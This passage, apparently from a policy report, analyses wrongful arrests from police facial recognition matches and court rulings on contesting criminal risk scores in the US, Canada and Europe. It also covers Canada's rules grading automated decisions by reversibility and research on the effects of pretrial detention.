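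In March 2020 the bank told Montgomery County police that her name came from facial recognition. The next month a detective wrote in an email that he was unsure how the bank had identified her and would need "a separate verification". There is no sign that anyone carried one out. Another detective compared the security images with her earlier arrest photographs, decided that they matched, and noted her 2017 arrest in Oklahoma for writing bad cheques. His application for charges attributed the identification to the bank's investigator and did not mention the face search.

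On 23 June 2021, Williams and her daughter were delivering food to a military base in Oklahoma when guards checked Williams's ID and found the warrant. She spent about three weeks in jail there and three months in jail in Montgomery County. Her lawyer was ready to call several alibi witnesses, but prosecutors dropped the case on 14 October, before trial. Two other counties had also charged her, so she was held in another jail until they dropped their cases on 13 and 17 December. Going by these dates, she spent 177 days in jail.

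The charges in all three counties rested on one search, although they might have looked like independent grounds for suspicion. The bank had told the other two police forces only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, who was already a suspect in Montgomery County. Her Facebook posts placed her in Oklahoma at the time of the fraud, and the detectives had a police record that listed a job there and no earlier contact with Maryland. This account comes from her lawyers, who support it with police emails and charging papers.

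### Why the checks failed

In each of these cases, someone compared the faces and agreed with the software. Resemblance is normally good evidence, because few innocent suspects happen to look like the offender. Its strength is a ratio:

chance that a guilty suspect resembles the image ÷ chance that an innocent suspect does

Suppose a guilty suspect resembles the image of the perpetrator 95% of the time. If police suspect someone because of a stolen bank card in their pocket, an innocent person might resemble the image only 1% of the time, so a resemblance multiplies the odds of guilt by 95. But facial recognition software picks candidates from millions of faces because they resemble the image. An officer who then compares the two pictures is mostly repeating the software's test, and an innocent candidate might pass it 90% of the time, so a resemblance multiplies the odds by only about 1.06.

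Knowing about the match may also lower the officer's standard, as a "same" label did for volunteers in the laboratory.

A photo line-up built around the software's candidate has the same weakness. A line-up normally protects innocent suspects because police chose them for reasons other than their face, so a witness who is guessing will pick them about one time in six. When software has chosen the suspect for looking like the offender, and the other five people look less like the offender, an honest witness will probably pick the suspect. Yu and Wessler list fourteen wrongful arrests in the United States, and line-ups of this kind contributed to at least seven of them. Detroit's police chief acknowledged the problem in 2023, after the city's third known case.

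Lawyers who criticise the technology disagree about line-ups. Eric Rice, who represents Lipps, told A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) that Fargo police should have shown witnesses her photograph in a line-up. Wessler warned in the same article that the match would still have tainted the result. Wessler has the better argument if the line-up comes straight after the search, because the witness is then judging a resemblance that the software and the detective have already found.

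Asking someone who knows the suspect to confirm a match does not reliably prevent wrongful arrests. In 2022, Maryland transit police asked Alonzo Sawyer's probation officer to confirm a match. The officer did so and later withdrew the identification, but too late to prevent Sawyer's arrest.

Officers also overlooked evidence unrelated to facial resemblance. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering both arms, unlike the man in the picture. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for carjacking. Trevis Williams, in New York, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Robert Dillon lived in Fort Myers, Florida, but police accused him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, several hours'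 drive away, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026).

Failing to disclose a face search also removes a check on it. The magistrate in Kimberlee Williams's case could not ask about a search that the application did not mention, and defence lawyers cannot challenge a search they do not know about. But disclosure is not enough on its own. In Lipps's case, the charging documents mentioned facial recognition, according to FOX 29, yet a prosecutor and a judge still approved the warrant. Fargo's prosecutors have since shown interest in training on the subject, which suggests that they had not known how little a match proves.

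### The police forces' replies

Police and technology companies reply that people, not software, decided to make these arrests. Zibolski said a prosecutor and a judge had both found probable cause against Lipps, and called this "the criminal justice system at work". Clearview told A&E that its product generates leads and does not identify anyone or recommend arrests. Detroit police said a match is only a tip and that three people must now approve it before investigators use it.

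The reply is accurate, but it weakens the case for human review as a safeguard. In Lipps's case, a detective, a prosecutor and a judge all accepted the same weak evidence. West Fargo police had the same match but decided they lacked the evidence to charge anyone, so the software did not make Lipps's arrest inevitable. Ian Adams, a criminologist, told CNN that most such failures are a problem of both technology and people.

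Fargo police have admitted errors, and in March 2026 they adopted a formal policy on facial recognition. They no longer use searches run by other local forces, and a commander reviews all identifications monthly. Zibolski apologised for the damage to the community's trust but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open and prosecutors could charge her again. In court, the city denies all her allegations and has asked a judge to dismiss her $10 million claim, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

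Police also defend facial recognition as a way to solve crimes, because it can give detectives a name when they have no other lead. After discovering the mistake about the fake ID, Fargo police sent the security footage to a state intelligence centre with trained staff, whose search produced other potential suspects. A ban would have prevented that search too. But finding potential suspects does not by itself solve a crime, and Adams said police forces are adopting AI tools so quickly that they have little to rely on except the sellers' promises.

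### The Detroit settlement

Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit on 28 June 2024, paying $300,000 without admitting liability. The city also agreed to enforce a police directive on facial recognition that its Board of Police Commissioners had approved that May, according to the ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024). A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

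ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* sets out the main rules:

- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a match, or because of a match and a line-up that directly followed it.
- They may not hold a line-up on the strength of a match alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
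- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used a match to obtain an arrest warrant.

ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports that police must tell a prosecutor if the audit finds an arrest made without independent evidence. A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit is complete.

These rules improve on the usual warning that a match is only a lead. According to the ACLU letter, police had received such a warning in most of the known wrongful arrests. But a detective can sincerely believe that comparing two photographs is the further investigation the warning requires. Under Detroit's rules, a line-up after a match does not count as further investigation. The EU's AI Act is as vague as the older warnings about what does count.

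Detroit's rules might not have covered everything that went wrong elsewhere. The ACLU has asked Montgomery County to adopt a stricter version, which would state that an officer's own comparison is not independent evidence, and to ban the use of searches run by outsiders. Those two additions address the failures in Kimberlee Williams's case, where a stranger ran the search and a detective confirmed the match by eye. Indiana has a similar restriction on line-ups in state law.

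Detroit police now use facial recognition far less often. *Detroit Police Department's Use of Facial Recognition Dramatically Down* (Lengel, 2026) reports 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 total was 91% lower than the 2023 total, which must therefore have been about 100. Three of the nine searches concerned murders, three aggravated assaults and two robberies, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records no searches in breach of policy in 2025 up to 28 December.

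The settlement probably contributed to the fall but was not the only cause. The police chief had already announced stricter rules in August 2023, after Woodruff's case became public.

Woodruff's arrest in February 2023 is Detroit's most recent known wrongful arrest, but the lack of later cases is weak evidence that each search has become safer. Hers was the only one known in a year with about 100 searches. Even if the risk per search had stayed at one in 100, nine searches a year would lead to a wrongful arrest only about once in 11 years. The rules have reduced the danger at least by making searches rare. They may also have deprived Detroit of some useful leads, which the counts do not measure.

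### Known cases and unknown totals

The ACLU's April 2026 count of fourteen covers only publicly known arrests in the United States. It leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges in his complaint that the department's policy treated matches only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused in November 2026 to dismiss his claim against the detective. His case brings the American total to at least fifteen, and Choudhury's arrest in England is a further case.

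Wessler believes the true number is much higher because police often do not tell judges or defence lawyers about a search. Some mistakes may also have ended in convictions. Phil Mayor, another ACLU lawyer, said that people identified by both a match and a line-up are often under strong pressure to plead guilty.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. At least four of the fourteen people were charged with crimes committed far from where they lived, which made it easier to prove that police had the wrong person. Someone who lives near the crime scene and was home alone at the time may have no such proof. Most of the people on the list are Black, which fits the evidence that the software makes more false matches for Black people. But the list alone doesn't show whether this pattern comes from the software, the make-up of police databases, or officers' choices about whom to investigate.

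Nobody knows how many facial recognition searches police run nationally, so fifteen arrests cannot be converted into an error rate. Fifteen would be alarming if police had run 1,000 searches, but it would be a tiny share of ten million. The number of wrong matches that officers catch is also unknown, because newspapers don't report it when a detective follows the rules and rejects a candidate who is too tall. West Fargo's decision not to charge anyone became public only because Fargo had acted on the same match.

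Police forces could collect most of the missing figures by recording each search, the reviewer's decision and what later evidence showed about the candidate. Detroit's weekly reports give the number of searches, the crimes involved and the number of leads, but not how many leads pointed to the right person.

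## Court rulings and the ability to contest a score

Alibi evidence, such as a bank statement from another state, ended several wrongful detentions that followed a face match. A defendant who disputes a risk score has no equivalent evidence, because nobody can prove in advance that they will stay out of trouble. The defendant can only challenge the facts behind the score, the formula that combined them, or the weight a judge gave the result. Courts in North America and Europe disagree about how much help defendants are legally entitled to in making these challenges.

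### What contesting a score takes

Paul, the invented New Orleans defendant, needs five things to get his score changed. He needs notice that the judge received a score. He needs access to the facts and the method behind it, so he can find the wrong entry and show that it mattered. If the method is more complex than adding up points, he needs expert help. His objection has to reach a forum that can change the outcome. If he is right, there has to be a remedy, such as a new score and a new hearing.

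Much of the writing on this subject starts from Danielle Citron's 2008 law review article, *Technological Due Process*. American law generally requires notice and a hearing before the government takes away someone's liberty or benefits. Citron argued that automation weakens both, because officials often cannot say which rule the software applied. In Colorado, programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the software that handled welfare claims. Citron proposed that government systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers who rely on a computer's output explain in detail why.

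In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban distinguish rights to contest AI decisions in two ways. A law can set out the procedure in detail or state only a general standard, and it can grant a procedure alone or also define when the person should win. The GDPR's right to contest a decision is very general on both counts and does not specify a deadline, a form of hearing or the grounds for success.

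Marco Almada argued in 2019 that a right to human intervention achieves little if a system's designers give people no means of using it. Almada proposed contestability by design, which means planning for challenges at every stage of building a system. For Paul, that could mean a report that lists the date of each missed hearing, so that he can point out that he was in jail on one of those dates.

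Whether people can find out how a score is calculated is often a matter of luck. *How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools* (Yeung and Harkens, 2023) describes HART, which police in Durham, England, used until recently to decide which arrested people could avoid prosecution by completing a four-month programme. Only people rated "moderate" were eligible, so someone wrongly rated "high" could lose the chance to avoid a criminal record. More is known about HART than is usual for such tools because a senior member of the force wrote a master's thesis on it and put it online. Police in London used the Gangs Matrix to rate people's risk of gang violence until 2024. They disclosed some of the factors but not their weights, and described the method as a "complex scoring system".

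English law has no special procedure for challenging such tools. Grace (2019) argues in *'Algorithmic impropriety' in UK policing?* that the ordinary grounds for asking a court to review a public decision already cover many of the problems. A claimant could object that officers let the tool's output determine their decision, ignored relevant information or followed an unfair procedure.

### Secret weights in Wisconsin

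The best-known ruling on a risk score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a police officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized", and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

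Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the weights as a trade secret. He relied on earlier cases in which judges had used sentencing reports that the defence had not seen. The Wisconsin justices found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions with their answers, including 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any wrong answers.

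That gave Loomis only half of the access he needed. Checking the answers would catch the wrong criminal histories that ProPublica's reporters found in Broward County, but a defendant who doesn't know the weights cannot show that a wrong answer changed the score. Paul can, because the PSA's public point tables show that one missed hearing moved him up a risk level. Rebecca Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* describes Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was refused parole after a high COMPAS score. He found a mistake in one of the answers but could not find out how much it had affected his score.

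Secrecy also left the justices unsure how COMPAS used gender. Loomis objected that it treated being a man as a risk factor, and the state replied that it only compared each person with others of the same gender. Neither side could show who was right, yet the court concluded that using gender made COMPAS more accurate. Whether gender makes a formula more accurate depends on how the formula uses it. In Broward County, women whom COMPAS rated high risk were rearrested less often than men with the same rating, so the version used there had not adjusted enough for gender.

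The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS if the sentencing report carried written warnings. These had to state that:

- the weights are secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies suggest the tool may rate too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population;
- its makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

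(The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the tool's developer had himself denied designing it for sentencing.)

A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge may treat it as one factor, but never the decisive one, in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. These uses are hard to separate, because an offender whom a judge considers unsafe to supervise in the community usually goes to prison. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to clarify that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it.

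The justices treated the judge's discretion as the main protection against a wrong score. They expected judges to disregard scores that conflicted with other facts, much as corrections staff were predicted to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. The warnings were meant to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, but they are the same in every case, so judges cannot use them to identify which scores are wrong. A judge who reads that the tool may overrate minority defendants also doesn't learn by how much. In Green and Chen's experiments, people could not tell how accurate a score had been on their own cases, and a general warning does little to help judges do better.

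Loomis also lost because the trial judge later said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. His lawyer accepted that the other factors were enough to support it. This reasoning makes such challenges hard to win, because the ruling requires judges to give independent reasons for a sentence, and those reasons then serve as evidence that the score made no difference. Judges may not be able to tell whether it did. Participants in Green and Chen's 2020 experiment gave risk more weight after seeing a score and did not seem to notice.

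Expert testimony did little to help Loomis contest his score. David Thompson, an expert for the defence, testified that courts did not know whether COMPAS compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis also argued that the tool would fail the test American courts use to keep unreliable science out of trials, but the justices did not consider this because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

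Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked lawyers on both sides how the tool worked and received few answers. They had also refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe. She would have required every judge who considers such a tool to discuss its strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least give an appeal court something to review.

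Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. His petition raised both the secrecy of the method and its use of gender and race, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. The Court declined in June 2017, so the state court's ruling binds only Wisconsin.

### A duty to check the tool in Canada

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, objected to five instruments that assess psychopathy or the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. He objected because their developers had tested them mainly on people who were not Indigenous. Canada's prison service had used results from some of the instruments when deciding on his security level, his requests for escorted absences and whether to recommend him for parole.

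Canadian law requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that a test score is itself information about the offender, so the service had to check that its tests worked for Indigenous prisoners. The government argued, and two of the nine judges agreed, that the duty covered only record-keeping. On that reading, the service would comply by copying a score into the file correctly, even if the test was worthless.

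A lower court had ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results, but the Supreme Court of Canada considered that the wrong test. It said he needed to show only that the service had reason to doubt the tools and had failed to take reasonable steps to check them. A former head of research at the service gave evidence that it had known of the concerns since 2000. The service had studied some other tools for the same reason and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but it had not studied these five.

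This allocation of the burden suits risk tools because the agency holds the outcome data and the prisoner doesn't. In his constitutional claims, by contrast, Ewert himself had to prove that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners was arbitrary or discriminatory. His own expert could not say whether any cultural bias was small and tolerable or "profound and intolerable", because the necessary research did not exist. He lost both claims, partly because the service had failed to fill that gap in knowledge.

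The victory took 18 years.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2000 | Ewert files his first internal complaint |
| June 2005 | The service closes it, saying that it is reviewing the tools |
| 2007 and 2008 | Two federal courts reject his challenge, partly because of that review |
| 2015 | A trial judge finds no evidence that the service finished the research, and rules for Ewert |
| 2016 | An appeal court overturns the ruling |
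| June 2018 | The Supreme Court of Canada declares that the service broke the law |

The judges issued a declaration, a formal statement that the service had breached its duty. The declaration did not cancel any decision about Ewert, who would have to challenge each one in a new case. The judges also did not restore the trial judge's order against using the tools' results for him. They held that the service must at least study how the tools perform for Indigenous prisoners if it wanted to keep using them, but they set no deadline.

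Six years later little had changed, according to the Office of the Correctional Investigator's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024). The office, Canada's prison ombudsman, had asked the service for updates at least five times. It found that the service still used the tools, had no validated instrument developed for or by Indigenous people, and had no timetable for one. The service had commissioned outside researchers to review 91 studies of 22 risk tools. The researchers found that most tools met the minimum standard of validity for Indigenous people, but that most also predicted less well for them than for others.

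Other research is more favourable to one tool. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals with a History* summarises a test of Static-99R, a revised version of one of the five instruments, on Canadian men convicted of sexual offences. Over ten years, the tool's AUC was 0.66 for Indigenous men and 0.72 for white men, so it was less able to distinguish those who reoffended from those who did not among Indigenous men. But its predicted reoffending rates matched the actual rates for Indigenous men, so it did not overestimate their risk overall. A related tool, Static-2002R, did overestimate it, although that comparison included only 101 Indigenous men and the researchers warned that more data could change the result.

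Ewert's suspicion may therefore be right for some tools and wrong for others. That doesn't weaken the ruling, which required the service to check the tools but didn't promise anyone a lower score. The Correctional Service of Canada has also rechecked the scale it uses to assign security levels, and its *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2024) reports that the scale still predicts outcomes for Indigenous men. Ewert did not challenge this scale, and the ombudsman wants outside experts to test it. In May 2025 the service published an overview of its research in response to the ombudsman's recommendations.

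### Facial recognition in Wales and New Jersey

South Wales Police used cameras to compare the faces of people in crowds with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident who was not on a watchlist, challenged the practice with help from the civil rights group Liberty. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled in his favour on three of his five grounds.

The first successful ground was that the rules left officers too much choice about whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the interference with privacy had no adequate legal basis. This also made the force's data protection assessment deficient. The last successful ground concerned equality law, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions might discriminate. The force had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes for women or for people from ethnic minorities.

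The police pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone was stopped. The judges accepted that this was an important safeguard but held that it did not fulfil the equality duty, and noted that people also make mistakes when identifying faces. The manufacturer had refused to release details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the police, who could not delegate their duty to a supplier. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the state could keep using a product whose maker would not explain how it worked, as long as a warning disclosed the secrecy.

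Like Ewert, Bridges won because a public body had failed to check a tool for bias. He did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the judges did not find that it was. He obtained a declaration, and the force could resume using the cameras under better rules.

Francisco Arteaga faced trial for the 2019 armed robbery of a shop in New Jersey. New Jersey investigators found no match for an image from the shop's security video. New York City police ran their own search and named Arteaga as a "possible match", and two witnesses then picked him out of photo line-ups. His lawyers asked which software New York had used, how often it made mistakes, what other candidates it had returned, whether anyone had edited the image, and how well trained the analyst was. The trial judge refused the request.

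In June 2023 a New Jersey appeals court reversed that decision in *State v. Arteaga*. It reasoned that the reliability of the search affected the reliability of everything that followed, including the witnesses' choices, and that the other candidates might point to someone else. Prosecutors had to hand over the information even though they did not plan to present the match at trial.

This addresses trade secrecy better than a warning does, because it lets a defence expert look for errors in the particular case. The list of other candidates may be more useful than the source code. If the software had rated four other men almost as similar as Arteaga, a jury would easily understand how little the match proved. But the ruling helps only defendants who know about the search, and in many of the known wrongful arrests, police had said little or nothing about the search.

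A court can also hear the dispute after the harm has occurred, as a federal court is doing with Alain Vizcay Osorio's claim against the Kentucky detective who arrested him. Such a claim can bring compensation but cannot prevent the arrest.

### European rulings on opacity and explanation

In June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on mass screening by law enforcement in *Ligue des droits humains*. Airlines must send passenger records to national authorities, which check them against databases and against criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group argued that this violated the rights to privacy and data protection.

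The judges upheld the system but interpreted it narrowly. They noted that at least five out of six passengers flagged by the automated search in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false positives when reviewed individually. They therefore required the authorities to have a person review each match before acting on it, apply clear criteria, and keep records so that the review could be checked later. This is more demanding than Wisconsin's trust in a judge's discretion because it regulates how reviewers reach their conclusions.

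The ruling also excluded self-learning systems that change their own criteria or weights without human review. The judges reasoned that such systems are opaque, so it might be impossible to work out why one had flagged a particular passenger. The passenger could then not challenge the result properly, which would endanger the right to an effective remedy. People must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work so that they can decide whether to go to court. In court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

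COMPAS and OxRec do not rewrite their own weights, so this exclusion would not apply to them. But the reasoning about remedies seems to apply to COMPAS, which is opaque because a company chose to keep its workings secret. A defendant who cannot find out why a score is high has the same difficulty contesting it, whether the reason is technical complexity or a trade secret.

Two further rulings, both about credit scores, interpret the GDPR. The GDPR doesn't govern policing or sentencing, so the rulings are at most a guide to how the EU's judges might read similar wording in the Law Enforcement Directive.

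In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case of a German woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would leave a gap, since the bank did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA, which did, would not have to tell her.

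Criminal justice systems often divide the work in the same way. Dutch probation officers run OxRec, and the court passes sentence without ever seeing the calculation. If judges extended SCHUFA to such cases, an official's signature would no longer settle whether the decision was automated, and judges would have to determine how heavily the official relied on the score. Agreement rates cannot establish that, so a claimant would need better evidence, such as a record of what the official thought before seeing the score.

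The Court of Justice decided the second credit case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which of her data were used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

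For Paul, an explanation of that kind would read, "Without the second missed hearing, your failure-to-appear score would be 4 instead of 5." He could act on it without an expert. But it would not expose a fault in the formula, because software with the wrong weights produces equally clear explanations. To find such a fault, an expert would still need the formula itself.

If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then balances the competing interests. National law may not let trade secrets prevail automatically. Wisconsin's justices could not do this balancing in Loomis's case because nobody gave them the weights to inspect.

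### A score that nobody can override

Wisconsin permitted COMPAS on the condition that the score does not decide the outcome. In Louisiana, a law that took effect in August 2024 bars prisoners from seeking parole if a tool called TIGER rates them above low risk, and ProPublica's reporting describes no way for the parole board to make an exception. One excluded prisoner was a nearly blind 70-year-old rated a moderate risk. Prison officials originally used TIGER to choose rehabilitation classes for prisoners, much as COMPAS was meant to guide treatment and supervision.

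Of Paul's five needs, the forum is the furthest from being met. A prisoner may be able to get a wrong conviction date corrected. But if every entry is right and the score is still a poor guide to him in particular, he has nowhere to challenge it. An expert report on his eyesight or his conduct in prison would not help, because the board cannot hear the case.

Challenging the rule itself is also hard. American courts generally hold that prisoners have no constitutional right to parole unless state law creates one, so Loomis's argument about fair procedure is weaker here. The English principle that officials must not let a tool decide for them would not help either, because in Louisiana the legislature took the decision away from officials. Under SCHUFA's reasoning, by contrast, TIGER would be an easy case because the score determines eligibility rather than just influencing it.

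One advantage of the rule is that Louisiana's legislators can say it treats prisoners with the same score alike, whereas Harris County's magistrates often disagreed about similar defendants. But this consistency is worth having only if the score is right, and the law gives prisoners no hearing in which to show that it is wrong.

### Can individual challenges expose faults in a system?

The main objection to relying on contestability is that it leaves the challenge to the people least able to make it. Paul may have a few minutes with a public defender before his hearing. Prisoners often have to start with an internal complaint. In Canada, the Office of the Correctional Investigator found that until recently a reply at the final level could take up to a year, and it has often described such delays as "like having no remedy at all". Rights that depend on persistence will also tend to favor people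 with education, money and good lawyers, which could widen the inequalities that critics of risk scores worry about.

A second part of the objection is that many faults can't be seen in a single case. Although OxRec's developers had published its formula, no defendant, lawyer or judge reported the swapped formulas in seven years. Bias against a group is even harder to see from one person's file. Canadian researchers who tested Static-2002R on 101 Indigenous men considered their result uncertain, and a prisoner knows only his own score.

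The usual reply is that one successful case can benefit everyone. Bridges had not been wrongly stopped, but his case established that a police force had scanned large crowds without checking its software for bias. Yeung and Harkens give the Dutch example of SyRI, a tool that authorities used to combine government records and flag people for possible welfare or tax fraud, which could lead to fines or prosecution. Campaign groups and a trade union federation sued, and in 2020 a court in The Hague declared SyRI unlawful, without any individual benefit claimant having to find out how it worked.

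Litigation also forces agencies to disclose what they know. Ewert's case put on record that the prison service had known about the problem since 2000. Hill and Wolfe argue in *Ewert v. Canada* that outsiders rarely see how prisons make decisions except through cases like this. Both lawyers represented Aboriginal Legal Services, one of ten organisations that joined the case to support or inform the arguments.

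Citron offers an economic version of the reply. American courts decide how much procedure to provide partly by comparing its cost with its benefit. Suppose an expert charges $20,000 to examine a tool's code. A judge may think that too much for one defendant facing two weeks in jail. But if the tool scores 40,000 people a year, the examination costs 50 cents per person, and any fault it finds can be corrected for everyone. Courts that count only the benefit to one defendant will refuse examinations that are well worth the money.

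Nobody in an ordinary criminal case has a reason to act on that calculation. A defence lawyer must put the client first. If a judge orders disclosure and the prosecutor responds with a generous plea offer, the client will probably accept it, and nobody will examine the software. Courts often protect trade secrets by letting a defence expert see the code on condition of confidentiality. This may help the defendant in that case, but the next defendant's expert has to start again.

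The rulings support the reply only in part. Bridges and Ewert exposed missing checks, which a court can establish by asking officials what they did. Neither case revealed a mistake in a calculation. Inspectors with access to the source code found OxRec's faults, and a researcher using public data found the one in ProPublica's files. Test cases are therefore a good way to force an agency to examine a tool, but a poor substitute for the examination. They also depend on organisations that choose which cases to support, so a fault that affects an unpopular group may go unchallenged for a long time.

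Agencies and public defenders could take some of the burden off the individual. Agencies could automatically tell every defendant about a score or face search, list the facts used and their dates, and publish the formula and anonymised outcomes. Public defenders could share one expert's findings across hundreds of clients. Ewert's rule that the agency must show it has checked its tools would spare prisoners the hardest part of the proof. The rule needs a deadline and someone to enforce it, because the Canadian prison service kept using the tools for years after losing the case.

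## Whether wrong decisions can be undone

Jeffrey Ewert won in Canada's highest court, but the ruling did not cancel any of the decisions that prison officials had made about him. Undoing a wrong decision can mean reversing it, ending its effects, or paying compensation for effects that nobody can end. A court can reverse a detention order in an afternoon, but that can leave in place effects such as a guilty plea, a lost job and an entry in a police file. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 in compensation, but his daughters had still watched the police take him away.

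### Rules that grade decisions by reversibility

Canada's federal government makes reversibility part of its rules on automation. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it puts a system into use. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and the department's duties increase with the level.

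| Level | Usual impact | Who may make the final decision | Outside review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | The system | None | None |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | The system | At least one expert, or a peer-reviewed article | None |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human | At least one expert, or a peer-reviewed article | Head of the department |
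| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A human | At least two experts, or a peer-reviewed article | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive kept its four levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide to the questionnaire updated in May 2026, still counts reversibility and duration, and human involvement still increases with the level.

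The directive covers more kinds of decision than European data protection law does. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that it applies even when a system only gives a score to an officer who then decides, so a department cannot avoid it by having an officer approve each decision. But it binds only about 97 federal institutions, and only for systems they developed, bought or significantly changed after 1 April 2020. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the federal police have used the assessment. The directive does not cover judges who decide on bail. It also does not cover the tools that Ewert challenged, unless the prison service has significantly changed them since April 2020.

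The scoring also limits how much reversibility counts. The questionnaire has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and the 20 of them on impact, which include reversibility and duration, are worth 52. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II, where the 2023 text lets software decide alone. A real system would collect some points elsewhere, but an irreversible decision does not by itself put a system at the top level. Departments that plan enough safeguards also get 15% taken off their score. This can move a system from 77% to 65%, and so from Level IV to Level III, even if the safeguards do nothing to make its decisions reversible. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing whether a harm can be undone counts as low risk.

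In its nonbinding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, UNESCO (2021) asks that a human make the final determination when a decision's impact is irreversible or hard to reverse, or when life and death may be at stake. Global Partners Digital (2021), a human rights group, welcomed the recommendation's statement that life-and-death decisions "should not be ceded to AI systems" but wanted human oversight of every decision with legal effects or serious human rights implications.

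Canada and UNESCO both respond to irreversibility by calling for a person to make the final decision. This does not make a wrong decision easier to undo. It may prevent some errors, though a detective, a prosecutor and a judge all approved the case against Angela Lipps.

### What a short detention does

Pretrial detention may have effects that last after release, even though a judge can end it at any time. Researchers cannot measure these effects simply by comparing detained defendants with released ones, because judges detain people who already have longer records and stronger cases against them.

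Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, got round this as the New York bail study did, by using courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, here in Philadelphia and Miami. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 1,000 defendants. The strict one detains 500 and the lenient one 400. Courts later convict 574 of the first judge's defendants and 560 of the second's. Chance made the two sets of people alike, so the 100 extra detentions must explain the 14 extra convictions:

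effect of detention = (574 − 560) ÷ (500 − 400) = 14 percentage points

These numbers are invented, but the answer matches the real one. The American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018) reports that, among more than 420,000 defendants, release lowered the chance of a guilty finding by 14 percentage points and of a guilty plea by 10.8 points.

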